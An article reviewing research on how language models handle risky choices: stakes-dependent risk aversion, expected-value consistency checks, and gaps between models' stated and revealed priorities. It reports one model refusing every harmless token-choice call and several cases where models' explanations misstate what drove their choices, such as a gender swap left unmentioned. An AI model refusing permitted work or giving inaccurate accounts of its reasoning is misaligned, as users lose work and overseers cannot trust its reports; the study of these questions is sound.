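Stable answers on one small gamble did not reliably predict how a model would treat large ones. In a second experiment, the gamble paid half or one and a half times its expected value with equal chance, and the expected value ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value at $10 million, where it would have accepted roughly $9.2 million in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. This risk premium rose from about 5% to about 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral throughout.

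Difficulty with arithmetic cannot explain this, because the prompt stated the gamble's expected value and asked for reasoning before the answer. Growing caution can be reasonable, since for most people a second $5 million is worth less than the first. But someone who tested GPT-5.6 Sol with $10 gambles and then let it manage millions would misjudge how cautious it is at those stakes.

Claude Opus 5 gave up about 15% of the expected value on the $10 million gamble, and about 20% on the token gamble when it chose for a person. These premiums need to be adjusted for risk before they are compared, because the token gamble's standard deviation was equal to its expected value, while the dollar gamble's was half its expected value. Dividing each premium by the standard deviation gives 0.30 for the dollar gamble and 0.20 for the token gamble, so the model was more averse to risk in the dollar gamble.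 Mikaelson and colleagues use an equivalent adjustment whenever they compare gambles with different spreads.

In a third experiment, the prompt specified whom the model was choosing for. The table gives certainty equivalents for the five models that this information affected and for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did not affect.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
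| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Kimi, Opus and GLM were clearly more careful with a person's tokens, which makes sense if they assume that people dislike risk. Llama's results are harder to interpret because all three of its scores lie between 9.5 and 10.5. It may have been risk-neutral throughout and only broken the tie at 10 differently.

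Attaching a consequence to the tokens usually made models more cautious. Depending on the version, the final number of tokens determined how many computer chips an AI got, how strongly its future answers were steered toward helpfulness, or how much money a person got. Of 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were toward the sure amount, but only two of those 18 (both for Claude Opus 5) exceeded one token. GPT-5.6 Sol again did not respond.

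The last step replaced tokens with 13 realistic decisions, such as choosing a crop variety or a level of autonomy for an AI system. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the scenarios, and it sometimes wrote that the gamble had the higher expected value before turning it down. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were far from risk-neutral in only one scenario, a choice for a teachers' pension fund between a certain return of 5.5% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%.

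Refusals can make a model impossible to measure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every call in which it had to choose tokens for itself, even though the tokens had no consequences. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their analysis because it refused so many calls. That was sensible, since the answers it did give might not have been typical.

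### Are newer models stable because they calculate?

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are stable because they increasingly choose by calculating expected value. A calculation gives the same result however the tester words the question, while an intuitive judgment may not. If they are right, the stability comes from how the models solve the problem and is not evidence of a settled attitude to risk.

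The best support comes from the older models, which moved toward risk neutrality whenever the format made the calculation easier. The increase in both stability and neutrality from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence, because almost everything else about these models changed too, and changes in training could have caused the two increases separately.

The hypothesis also needs some qualification. GPT-5.6 Sol became cautious at high stakes even when the prompt gave the expected value, so newer models do not all simply maximize it. Models can also give stable answers without calculation. In scenarios where a bad result had a stated consequence, such as closing a bridge, models stayed well below risk neutrality, but changes to the prompt moved their switching points by only 1% to 6% of the range. When a bad result just meant less revenue or fewer trips, the switching points moved by 15% to 24%.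 Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that any clear rule produces stable answers, whether the rule is to maximize expected value or never to risk closing the bridge.

Older models usually calculated the expected value too, but more often based their choice on details of the scenario instead. The change seems to be in how readily models act on the calculation, not in whether they can do it.

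Gambles whose expected value is harder to calculate, such as a 37% chance of 23 tokens, would make a better test. Every gamble in these experiments had even odds, so the expected value was the midpoint between two numbers. If calculation produces the stability, answers to harder gambles should become less stable when the model has little room to reason. Because the odds were always even, the experiments also didn't compare P-bets with $-bets, and they collected no prices. A model could therefore pass all of these tests and still choose one bet while pricing the other higher.

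### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about calculation by comparing 20 models with 360 people. They presented three pairs of options both as gains and as losses of the same amounts.

| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
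| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

Each model answered each version of a question ten times. Ge and colleagues then correlated each model's choice percentages with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher expected value. Three leading models trained for reasoning (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations between 0.86 and 1. Four conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were below 0.5, and people were at 0.14. No leading model resembled people closely. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 between its choices and theirs.

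Open-weight models divided into the same two groups. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5 7B behaved like the conversational models, while a version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups. It probably is, but models with this training also tend to write out calculations before answering, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the training from the effect of calculating first. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because six of the 20 models are intermediate versions from the training of a single family, Olmo 3.

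Conversational models chose differently when asked to explain their choices. Most of them came closest to maximizing expected value when the prompt asked for one brief sentence of explanation. Asking for a brief mathematical explanation often moved them away again. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, moved further from maximizing expected value under both requests. More than half of the reasoning models barely changed, but two of the larger open ones, Qwen3 30B Thinking and Olmo 3 32B Think, shifted noticeably when asked for a mathematical explanation.

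These results don't show that writing an explanation improves or harms a decision. The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, and Ge and colleagues did not control which came first. If a conversational model writes the letter first, the explanation cannot affect the choice, and any change must come from being asked for one. A tester could separate these effects by requiring the letter first in half the calls and last in the other half.

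When outcome histories replaced stated odds, the leading conversational models' choices moved sharply away from expected value, but the leading reasoning models' choices changed much less. Open reasoning models also changed a great deal. Some of this may be chance, because the first pair of options differs by only 36 cents in expected value, so a 20-draw history will make the worse option look better nearly half the time.

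The same answers can give different measures of risk attitude, depending on the formula fitted to them. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, to the human choices. Both versions have a risk-preference parameter that equals 1 for a risk-neutral chooser and approaches 0 for an extremely risk-averse one. The estimate for people was 0.87 with one version and 0.04 with the other, although the two fitted about equally well. A tester should be wary of a single parameter reported without a measure of fit and a second formula for comparison.

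### Fifty models and five methods

Ouyang and colleagues make the strongest claim for stable risk profiles. They gave 50 models five tasks, 100 times each. The models labeled themselves risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, and rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. They also decided how much of $10 to invest, chose among six gambles of increasing risk, and divided money between a stock fund and a Treasury bond.

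"Stable" here means that models kept roughly the same ranking when the stakes rose. In the three money tasks, the original ranking accounted for 45% to 95% of the variation in rankings at ten or a hundred times the stakes. The labels also predicted behavior somewhat. A model that always called itself risk-loving would rate its willingness to take risks about 3.6 points higher than one that always called itself risk-neutral. In each money task, however, only one of the two labels, risk-averse or risk-loving, reliably predicted behavior.

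This is good evidence that models differ from one another in lasting ways, but it doesn't show that any model has the same attitude at every scale, because a ranking can stay the same while every model changes. In the Rethink Priorities stakes experiment, for example, all four leading models became markedly more averse to risk between $10 and $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was still the least cautious and Claude Sonnet 5 the most cautious, with the other two in between, so the models were stable by Ouyang and colleagues' standard.

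Many of the 50 models were also small and are now old. They had to reply with only a number or a label. Ouyang and colleagues avoided chain of thought in case it altered the preferences they wanted to measure. Their results therefore come from answers given without written reasoning, while the results for newer models often come from answers that follow a calculation.

In a further experiment, five models were trained on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. On average, a 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking. The effect was largest in Mistral 7B, whose average investment fell from $5.65 to $1.05 out of $10. Mistral became more cautious on all five tasks, which is stronger evidence of a change in its risk attitude than a change on one task would be.

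It is less certain that this caution persists when the model is told to adopt a different risk attitude. When told to be risk-loving, neutral or averse, the retrained Mistral invested 3.92, 3.43 and 3.61 of 10 points in the stock fund, respectively. It invested slightly more when told to be averse than when told to be neutral, so it may have stopped following the instruction. Its score on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%, which suggests that training on fewer than 200 examples changed more than its ethics.

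### How far the measures explain the disagreement

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, seems to contradict the trend toward risk neutrality. The researchers asked 12 models six classic questions about preferences and found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 gave mostly typical human answers to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four.

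The models' release dates explain part of the conflict. The most advanced models in that experiment were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. The Rethink Priorities series of OpenAI models starts with the GPT-4 generation, whose full-sized models were still risk-averse. Later models moved toward risk neutrality. Preferences could have become more human-like up to the GPT-4 generation and less so once developers trained models to reason. Asking current models the same six questions would test this.

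The definitions also differ. In one question, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In a second version, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both versions, but most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues classify that pattern as human-like and irrational, and count a model as rational if it takes the sure option both times.

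Ge and colleagues' measure of consistency between gains and losses treats a similar pattern in the opposite way. It gives a perfect score to a chooser whose preference flips when gains become losses, such as someone who takes a sure gain of $3,500 but gambles to avoid a sure loss of $3,500. Someone who avoids risk in both cases scores zero. That rule is right for an expected-value maximizer, who should flip, but it penalizes steady risk aversion. It may explain why people scored surprisingly well. The human scores also come from group percentages, which can stay the same while individuals change their minds.

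The table applies each standard to two imaginary models whose attitudes never change, one always risk-averse and the other always risk-neutral.

| Standard | Always risk-averse | Always risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its rank as stakes rise (Ouyang and colleagues) | Passes unless other models overtake it | Passes unless other models overtake it |
| Keeps its switching point when the prompt changes (Mikaelson and colleagues) | Passes | Passes |
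| Flips between gains and losses (Ge and colleagues, $5,000 pair) | Fails | Passes |
| Takes the sure option in both versions (Bini and colleagues) | Passes | Depends on how it breaks ties |
| Bids cautiously in the full and shortened coin games (Huang and colleagues) | Passes | Fails |

The last row accounts for the St. Petersburg results. Huang and colleagues tested whether models' bids respond to changes in the game as a cautious person's would. A model that bids $10 on the endless game and $21 on the 20-toss version fails this test, even if it follows a simple rule: bid the expected value whenever it is finite. Most of their models answered with reasoning turned off, so calculation can influence a bid even without written working. Telling models to imagine being human left 65% of the response patterns unchanged.

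If training for harmlessness and honesty makes models cautious, as Ouyang and colleagues found, heavily trained current models should be cautious too. Claude Opus 5 is, but most of its competitors are close to risk-neutral when stakes are small. Reasoning training may have offset the effect, or the effect may be limited to small models retrained on a few examples. Giving the token and stakes tests to one current model before and after each stage of its training would help resolve this disagreement.

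## Checking whether a model follows its own expected-value calculation

Most current models can calculate the expected value of a simple gamble, and many include the calculation in their answers. A tester can therefore check whether the choice in each answer follows the calculation, without using prices or fitted curves. This check requires more care than counting how often the model picks the option with the higher expected value.

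### Scoring a single answer

1. Extract the calculation. Copy out the expected value that the answer gives for each option, and any decision rule it states.
2. Check the arithmetic against the payoffs and probabilities in the prompt.
3. Note which option the model's own figures favor, even if they are wrong.
4. Compare that option with the choice.
5. If the choice does not follow a correct calculation, record why: wrong arithmetic, a tie, an override with a stated reason, or an override without one.

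Answers that contain no calculation need a separate count, because there is nothing to compare the choice with.

Suppose the question offers a 20% chance of $20 or a sure $3. A model that writes 0.2 × $20 = $2 and takes the $3 has made an arithmetic error but followed its own calculation. A model that correctly writes $4 and still takes the $3 has gone against its calculation, whether or not it gives a reason. This is a contradiction only if the model also said it would choose by expected value. If the sure amount were $4, the two options would have the same expected value, and either choice would be consistent with the calculation.

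The table shows three invented models that each answer 100 questions. Five of the questions are ties, and the scoring script counts those as misses.

| Type of answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a correct calculation | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Follows wrong arithmetic | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Tie | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Override with a stated reason | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Override without a reason | 0 | 0 | 13 |

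All three models have a raw agreement rate of 80%, but they have different problems. Model A always chooses the option with the higher expected value by its own figures, so a calculator would fix its errors. With Model B, someone has to judge whether its reasons are acceptable. Model C is the hardest to rely on, because in 13 cases nothing in the answer explains the choice.

Measuring agreement with the model's own figures and leaving out ties is only a partial improvement. Model A's score rises to 100%, but B and C get similar scores, 84% and 86%, even though only one of them explains its overrides.

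A high rate can also come from the choice of questions. If the gamble has the higher expected value in 80 of 100 questions, a model that always gambles will score 80% without calculating anything. The sure amount should therefore be the better option in about half the questions.

### How often each kind of mismatch occurs

Mikaelson and colleagues sorted real answers in a similar way. They took an older and a newer model from each of seven families and collected all 13,538 answers in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. The questions came from their realistic scenarios and from a version of the token game that paid a person money.

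Two judge models from other developers read each answer without knowing which model had written it. They attributed the choice to a miscalculation, the scenario, a risk preference that the model had assumed, or something else. A third model voted when they disagreed. The researchers used a type of judgment only if the first two judges agreed much more often than they would by chance (a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

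Miscalculation explained at most 5% of these choices for each model outside the GLM family, and up to 11% for GLM models. In nearly all the rest, the model either overrode its calculation in some way or didn't calculate at all. The gambles had even odds, which kept the arithmetic easy, so harder gambles might produce more errors.

Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of the answers that went against it. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%). A tester who assumed that every answer contained a calculation would misclassify a large share of such answers from these three models.

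The arithmetic check can also wrongly flag answers that calculate a different quantity. In 82 answers, the model calculated something other than the plain expected value, most often what an investment would be worth after ten years of compound growth. The first round of checking flagged these as mistakes, and Mikaelson and colleagues then counted them separately. A tester should check each figure against the quantity the model set out to calculate before asking whether it was the right quantity.

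The judges could not reliably tell whether an answer that discussed the scenario had deliberately set the scenario aside before following the expected value (kappa = 0.22). A stated reason for overriding the expected value seems easier to identify than a deliberate decision to follow it.

### Calculating the higher value and declining it

Mikaelson and colleagues print some answers in which a model overrides its own calculation and states why. In the teachers' pension scenario, Claude Opus 5 was offered a certain 6% a year or an even chance of 12% or 2%. It correctly calculated that the gamble would return 7% on average. It also calculated that over ten years each dollar would grow to $1.79 with the certain return, and to $3.11 or $1.22 with the gamble, for an average of $2.16.

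Both calculations favored the gamble, but Opus 5 chose the 6%. Its main reason was that a pension fund owes fixed payments, so the fund should maximize the chance of meeting them, not the average return. It added that retired teachers could do little to recover from a shortfall.

The choice follows from the stated aim if the fund needs each dollar to grow to $1.60, because the certain return always reaches that target and the gamble reaches it only half the time. But the prompt gave no target. If the fund needed $2, only the gamble could reach it, and the same aim would favor the opposite choice. The answer is coherent, but it assumes a target that a real fund manager would want to see stated.

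In another scenario, an AI system chooses between two frameworks that set how many of every 100 decisions it may make without human review. One guarantees a fixed number, and the other gives an even chance of 80 or 10. When the guaranteed number was 14, Opus 5 correctly calculated that the gamble had an expected value of 45, but it chose the guarantee. It wrote, "I don't think expected autonomy is the right thing to optimize here." It argued, among other reasons, that human oversight catches errors it might miss, and that an AI system should earn trust through its record instead of winning it on a coin flip.

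Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol both calculated the gamble's expected value as 45 and chose it over a guaranteed 34. GPT-5.6's short answer ended "so I choose B based on expected value". The difference in the guaranteed amounts does not weaken the contrast, because a model that turns down 34 for this gamble should also turn down 14.

The reason Opus 5 gave would apply to almost any guaranteed amount. Mikaelson and colleagues' estimates imply that its switching point in this scenario was near the bottom of the range, meaning that it chose nearly any guaranteed amount over the gamble. The reason therefore fits its other choices well, although only intervening on the reasoning could show that the reason produced those choices.

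Both Opus 5 answers override the expected-value calculation, but neither is self-contradictory, because neither includes a commitment to go by expected value. A raw agreement rate would count them as failures and the Gemini and GPT answers as successes. That ranking is strange for the autonomy question, since many people would prefer an AI system that doesn't gamble for more freedom from review.

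### Irrelevant images and the choice of a stock

A model can also choose against its own estimates without stating a reason. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, each play 100 games of six choices between a bond and a stock. The bond always paid $3, and the stock either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad one had a 25% chance. In each game, the stock was equally likely to be good or bad, and it stayed the same for all six choices.

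Each of the six turns had four steps:

1. The model looked at a picture and described the memories it brought to mind.
2. It chose the stock or the bond.
3. It learned what the stock had paid.
4. It stated the probability that the stock was a good one.

The pictures ranged from a murder scene to a marriage proposal, and ten volunteers rated how positive or negative each one was. According to the instructions, the pictures had no connection to the investment.

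The models replied to the investment question with only "stock" or "bond", so there was no written calculation to extract. The stated probability allows a tester to do the calculation for them. If p is the probability that the stock is good, the chance of a $10 payoff is

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

The chance of losing $10 is the remainder, 0.75 − 0.5p. The stock's expected value in dollars is therefore

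10(0.25 + 0.5p) − 10(0.75 − 0.5p) = 10p − 5

The stock's expected value exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8. If the stock has had one more payoff than losses, the correct p is 0.75 and the stock is worth $2.50. If it has had two more, p is 0.9 and the stock is worth $4. A risk-neutral investor should therefore choose the stock only when its payoffs outnumber its losses by at least two. Zheng compared each choice with the probability the model had stated on the previous turn, or with 50% on the first turn.

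The models bought the stock more often when the picture was more positive. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups by rating, and each step up raised the share of stock choices by 1.68 percentage points. The headline increase of 16.8 points multiplies that by ten, but there are only nine steps from the lowest group to the highest, so 15.1 points would be a better estimate of the full range. Simply comparing positive with negative pictures gives a difference of 11 to 12 points. Sports pictures also had an effect, so the models were not just responding to hints about financial markets.

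Each step up in the ratings changed the stated probabilities by about 0.03 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. They were also accurate, averaging 49% when the correct average was 50%.

The models also bought the stock too often overall. They chose it 46% of the time, although their stated probabilities could have exceeded 0.8 in at most a quarter of cases. The excess remained when Zheng removed the pictures, gave the assets the neutral names "Asset 1" and "Asset 2", or told the models to base the choice only on their stated probability.

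That excess is not strong evidence of a contradiction, because the 0.8 cutoff assumes risk neutrality. A risk-seeking model could reasonably buy at a lower probability. A model might also buy whenever the stock is more likely to be good than bad and still obey the instruction about inputs, which did not say what rule to apply to them. The effect of the pictures is much stronger evidence. At the same stated probability, the models bought more often after a positive picture than after a negative one, and no fixed attitude to risk would produce that difference.

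Zheng attributes the effect to the memories the models described. Among responses to the same picture, more cheerful descriptions went with more stock purchases. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that both the picture and the model's own text affect its purchases.

Zheng also trained copies of GPT-4o mini on invented text. Copies trained on positive financial news bought the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for those trained on negative news. Even restaurant reviews had an effect (51% after positive reviews and 42% after negative ones). But training on the reviews also seems to have changed the stated probabilities, so the review result is better evidence that irrelevant text affects risk-taking than that the model's choices don't match its beliefs.

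Part of the contrast between choices and probabilities comes from the order of the questions. In the main experiment, the choice came straight after the picture, but the probability question came later, once the model had seen the stock's latest result. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture and the choice second, each step up in the ratings raised the stated probability by 0.38 points, or about 3.4 points over the full range. The choices still responded more strongly, so the order doesn't explain the whole difference. A tester comparing an estimate with a choice should ask for them in both orders.

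The effect was also much smaller in newer models. Each step up in the ratings raised stock purchases by 2.44 points in the five GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but by about 0.3 points in the three GPT-5.4 models. The headline figure averages the two groups, so it should not be quoted as an estimate for a current model. The pictures had nearly three times as much effect when a model had reported low confidence in its probability estimates.

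Because the models could reply with only one word, every departure from their estimates would count as an override without a reason, though they might have explained some of these if the format had allowed it. Repeating the experiment with longer answers would show whether the models mention the picture, give another reason, or calculate 10p − 5 and stop responding to the pictures.

### Knowing the rule and not acting on it

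Bandit tasks test whether a model follows a calculation over a series of actions. A player repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with an unknown average reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. On each turn, the player can press the button that has given the best rewards so far or try a new one that might be better.

A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which scores each button and selects the one with the highest score. The score is the button's average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks each time that button is pressed. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example in which the bonus after n presses is √(1/n). A button with an average reward of 0.54 after four presses scores 0.54 + 0.5 = 1.04. An untried button has an infinite score, so following the rule means trying every button once before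 repeating any.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. The model played 64 games of 50 presses each, and its written calculation identified the right button in 87% of its answers. When the calculation was right, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the button with the highest score among those it had already tried, which Schmied and colleagues call the greedy action.

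The paper gives the second figure as 64% in its introduction and 58% in its results. It is also not fully clear whether the 58% is a share of the correct calculations or of all answers. If it is a share of all answers, the greedy share after a correct calculation would be 67%. With any of these figures, the model usually calculated correctly and then chose an option other than the one its calculation favored.

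This is a clearer failure than either of the Opus 5 answers, because the instructions specified the rule and the model had already applied it in writing. It is also a narrow failure, because by these definitions the greedy button and the right button can differ only while at least one button is untried. When software made the model try every button at the start, Gemma 2 27B performed almost as well as the UCB rule. Its main difficulty seems to have been pressing an untried button, not acting on calculations in general.

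Training can reduce that reluctance. After Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest version of Gemma 2 on the rewards it earned, the share of buttons it tried rose by 12 percentage points. All the models they tested are small by current standards and now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model would make the same mistake. The method is still useful because it distinguishes a model that can't work out the right action from one that works it out but doesn't take it.

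To adapt the single-answer scoring procedure to a model that acts as an agent, the tester should score the action the agent takes, not the one it announces, and compare that action with the agent's last calculation before taking it. For example, an agent might write that an untried supplier has the best expected value and then order from the usual one.

The tester should also not treat every step as separate evidence. An agent that never tries the new supplier learns nothing about it, so the same calculation and mismatch can recur for the rest of the game. Fifty mismatches in one game may reflect a single mistake, so the report should give the number of games affected as well as the number of mismatched actions.

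## Checking whether stated priorities predict choices across many cases

A model can misdescribe its priorities even if its choice in each answer follows from the calculation it gives. A priority is a weight, such as how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. Any single decision is consistent with a wide range of weights, but a tester can estimate the weight from many decisions, ask the model to state it, and compare how well the estimated and stated weights predict the model's choices.

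### Inferring costs from decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to medical diagnosis. They gave models descriptions of patients who might have structural heart disease, diabetes, a fever or colic.

Diagnosis suits the method because each ratio of costs implies a definite threshold. Suppose a model must either diagnose an illness or rule it out. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed illness cost r. If the patient has the illness with probability p, ruling it out has an expected cost of p × r, and diagnosing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Diagnosing is cheaper when pr is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to

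p > 1/(1 + r)

If a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm (r = 9), the model should diagnose anyone whose probability of illness is above 10%. If a missed illness is three times as bad (r = 3), the threshold is 25%. A patient at 15% gets a diagnosis under the first ratio but not under the second. Patients at 5% or 40% get the same decision either way, so their cases can't show which ratio the model uses.

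The models could also defer the decision until after further tests. If deferring is half as bad as a false alarm and r = 9, deferring has the lowest expected loss for any probability between about 6% and 50%, so the patient at 15% is now sent for tests.

Models don't decide with perfect consistency, so no set of costs will reproduce every decision. Yamin and colleagues therefore fitted a logit model, a standard tool in economics that allows for some randomness:

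1. Ask the model for the probability that each patient has the condition.
2. In a separate call, ask whether it would diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.
3. Pick trial values for the three costs. Use the model's own probability to calculate the expected cost of each action for each patient.
4. Turn the expected costs into predicted chances. The chance of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of minus its expected cost, so cheaper actions are likelier but not certain.
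5. Adjust the three costs until the decisions that the model actually made are as likely as possible.

If a false diagnosis costs 1 and a missed case costs 9, the expected cost for the patient with a 15% chance of disease is 0.85 for diagnosing and 1.35 for ruling out. Ignoring deferral, the formula then predicts a diagnosis 62% of the time. Multiplying both costs by ten leaves the threshold at 10% but raises that figure to 99%. The overall size of the costs therefore reflects how consistently the model decides, and only their ratios describe its priorities.

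### Stated costs against fitted costs

Yamin and colleagues then asked each model for the three costs, in general and for specific patients. For each set of costs, they used the model's own probability to find the action with the lowest expected cost, and counted how often the model had chosen it.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
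| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The penalties the models stated for each error matched 24% to 60% of their decisions, while penalties fitted to their decisions matched 61% to 82%. The models usually rated a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied.

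The comparison is biased toward the fitted costs because Yamin and colleagues scored them on the same decisions they had used for the fit. They describe no separate set of decisions for testing. The advantage is probably modest, since three numbers are too few to encode many individual cases. In four of the 16 combinations of model and condition, a set of stated costs matched more decisions than the fitted ones did. This is possible because the fit maximizes the likelihood of the decisions, not the number of exact matches.

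A larger concern is that some models deferred almost every time. A deferral cost near zero reproduces that behavior almost perfectly, but so would the rule "always defer", which requires no costs. Near-constant deferral may explain the close fit for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning on diabetes, where fitted costs matched 98.6% of decisions and stated costs matched none. A fairer test would compare the accuracy of the fitted costs with that of always predicting each model's most common action.

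The prompt asked what the relative costs "should be", and the general version described the task as helping to design a clinical decision support system. A model could recommend sensible costs for such a system without describing how it makes its own decisions. The low match rates are therefore good evidence that users can't predict a model's choices from the costs it recommends, but weaker evidence that the models misreport their own priorities.

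The percentages also depend on which patients are in the test. If a model's stated ratio is 9 but its choices fit a ratio of 3, the two ratios predict different choices only for patients with probabilities between 10% and 25%. If the test included no patients in that range, the stated ratio would predict every choice correctly despite being three times too high.

Yamin and colleagues put the fitted costs to a harder test by changing the prompts. When a prompt specified which costs to use, the fitted costs predicted moderately well how much a model's decisions would improve (a correlation of 0.56 between predicted and actual gains). When a prompt instead supplied an accurate probability for the patient, the predictions failed (a correlation of −0.26). Adding a probability made models defer less, as if their priorities had changed, even when the probability was the model's own estimate from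 a separate call. A cost ratio fitted under one prompt may therefore not apply under another that adds only the model's own estimate.

### General principles and concrete scenarios

Most stated priorities are vaguer than a cost ratio. Gu and colleagues applied their measure of the gap between stated and revealed preferences, described in the first section, to 23 questions of principle about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and other matters. They asked the model each question in ten paraphrases, then gave it concrete scenarios, changing one detail at a time.

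The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale where 0 means the model acts on a principle exactly as often as it endorses it. On questions about risk, the average was 0.466 for GPT-4.1 and 0.260 for Gemini. GPT-4.1's gap on one of the six risk questions was 1, the maximum. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, so Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

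Some of these gaps come from scenarios that don't closely match the principle. Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 the general question of whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner, and it answered yes. As "Peter", it then picked a very attractive woman over one with a higher income, but as "Kate", it picked the man with the higher income. They count the second choice as a deviation. But the general question was about people's behavior, not the model's values, and someone can hold a view about people on average without expecting Kate to fit it.

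In another example, the model agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, then refused to swerve a car into two people to save five. This also counts as a deviation, although the principle mentioned only one death. The averages therefore overstate how often the models contradict themselves, though they do show that answers to broad questions poorly predict choices in these scenarios.

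The Peter and Kate scenarios differed only in genders and names, yet GPT-4.1 gave different answers. Its explanation for Kate's choice cited compatibility and financial stability but did not mention gender. A tester who read only that explanation would not have known that changing the genders and names changed the answer.

The gap between stated priorities and choices also depends on whether a model can decline to take a side. *Mind the Gap* compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, when asked general questions with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation (1 for identical order, 0 for no relationship) was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side in both the general questions and the dilemmas. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general questions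 and only its firm answers counted. Agreement rose in the same way across the models tested.

When neutral answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, many models declined to choose so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. A model's firm answers to general questions therefore seem to predict its choices better than forced answers do, but only when it has to act. Putting a model's own stated ranking in the prompt did not reliably make its choices match that ranking, and it made agreement worse for the Claude models.

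### Naming the reason for a choice

A model's account of what mattered most in a particular decision is more specific than a general principle. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared such accounts with weights inferred from choices and tested the weights on held-out problems.

Each problem offered two drugs, policies or software products, rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Neither option was better on all four. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model picked one option and named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers fitted a weight for each attribute to the choices on 400 problems and used the weights to predict choices on another 100. They did this for four small models, each with and without extended reasoning.

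The weights predicted 80.4% of choices on the new problems. Weighting every attribute equally was about 11% less accurate, so the models favored some attributes over others. But the attribute a model named had the most influence, according to the weights, only 61.0% of the time.

That figure understates the models' self-knowledge. Freedman and Toni scored the named attribute against the choice their weights predicted rather than the one the model made. The two choices differed about a fifth of the time, and in those cases a model that gave a good reason for its actual choice would still count as wrong. Among the cases where the choices agreed, the match rate could be as high as 76%.

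Guessing would also produce many matches, because there are only three attributes to name. If all three ratings were equally likely and a model always picked the option that led on more attributes, an attribute named at random would favor that option about 59% of the time. The models' explanations are therefore more accurate than guessing, but perhaps not by much.

Disagreement was also more common when the top two attributes had similar influence. When Freedman and Toni scored against the actual choice, the named attribute differed from the inferred one in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where the top two were closest in influence, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where one attribute stood out.

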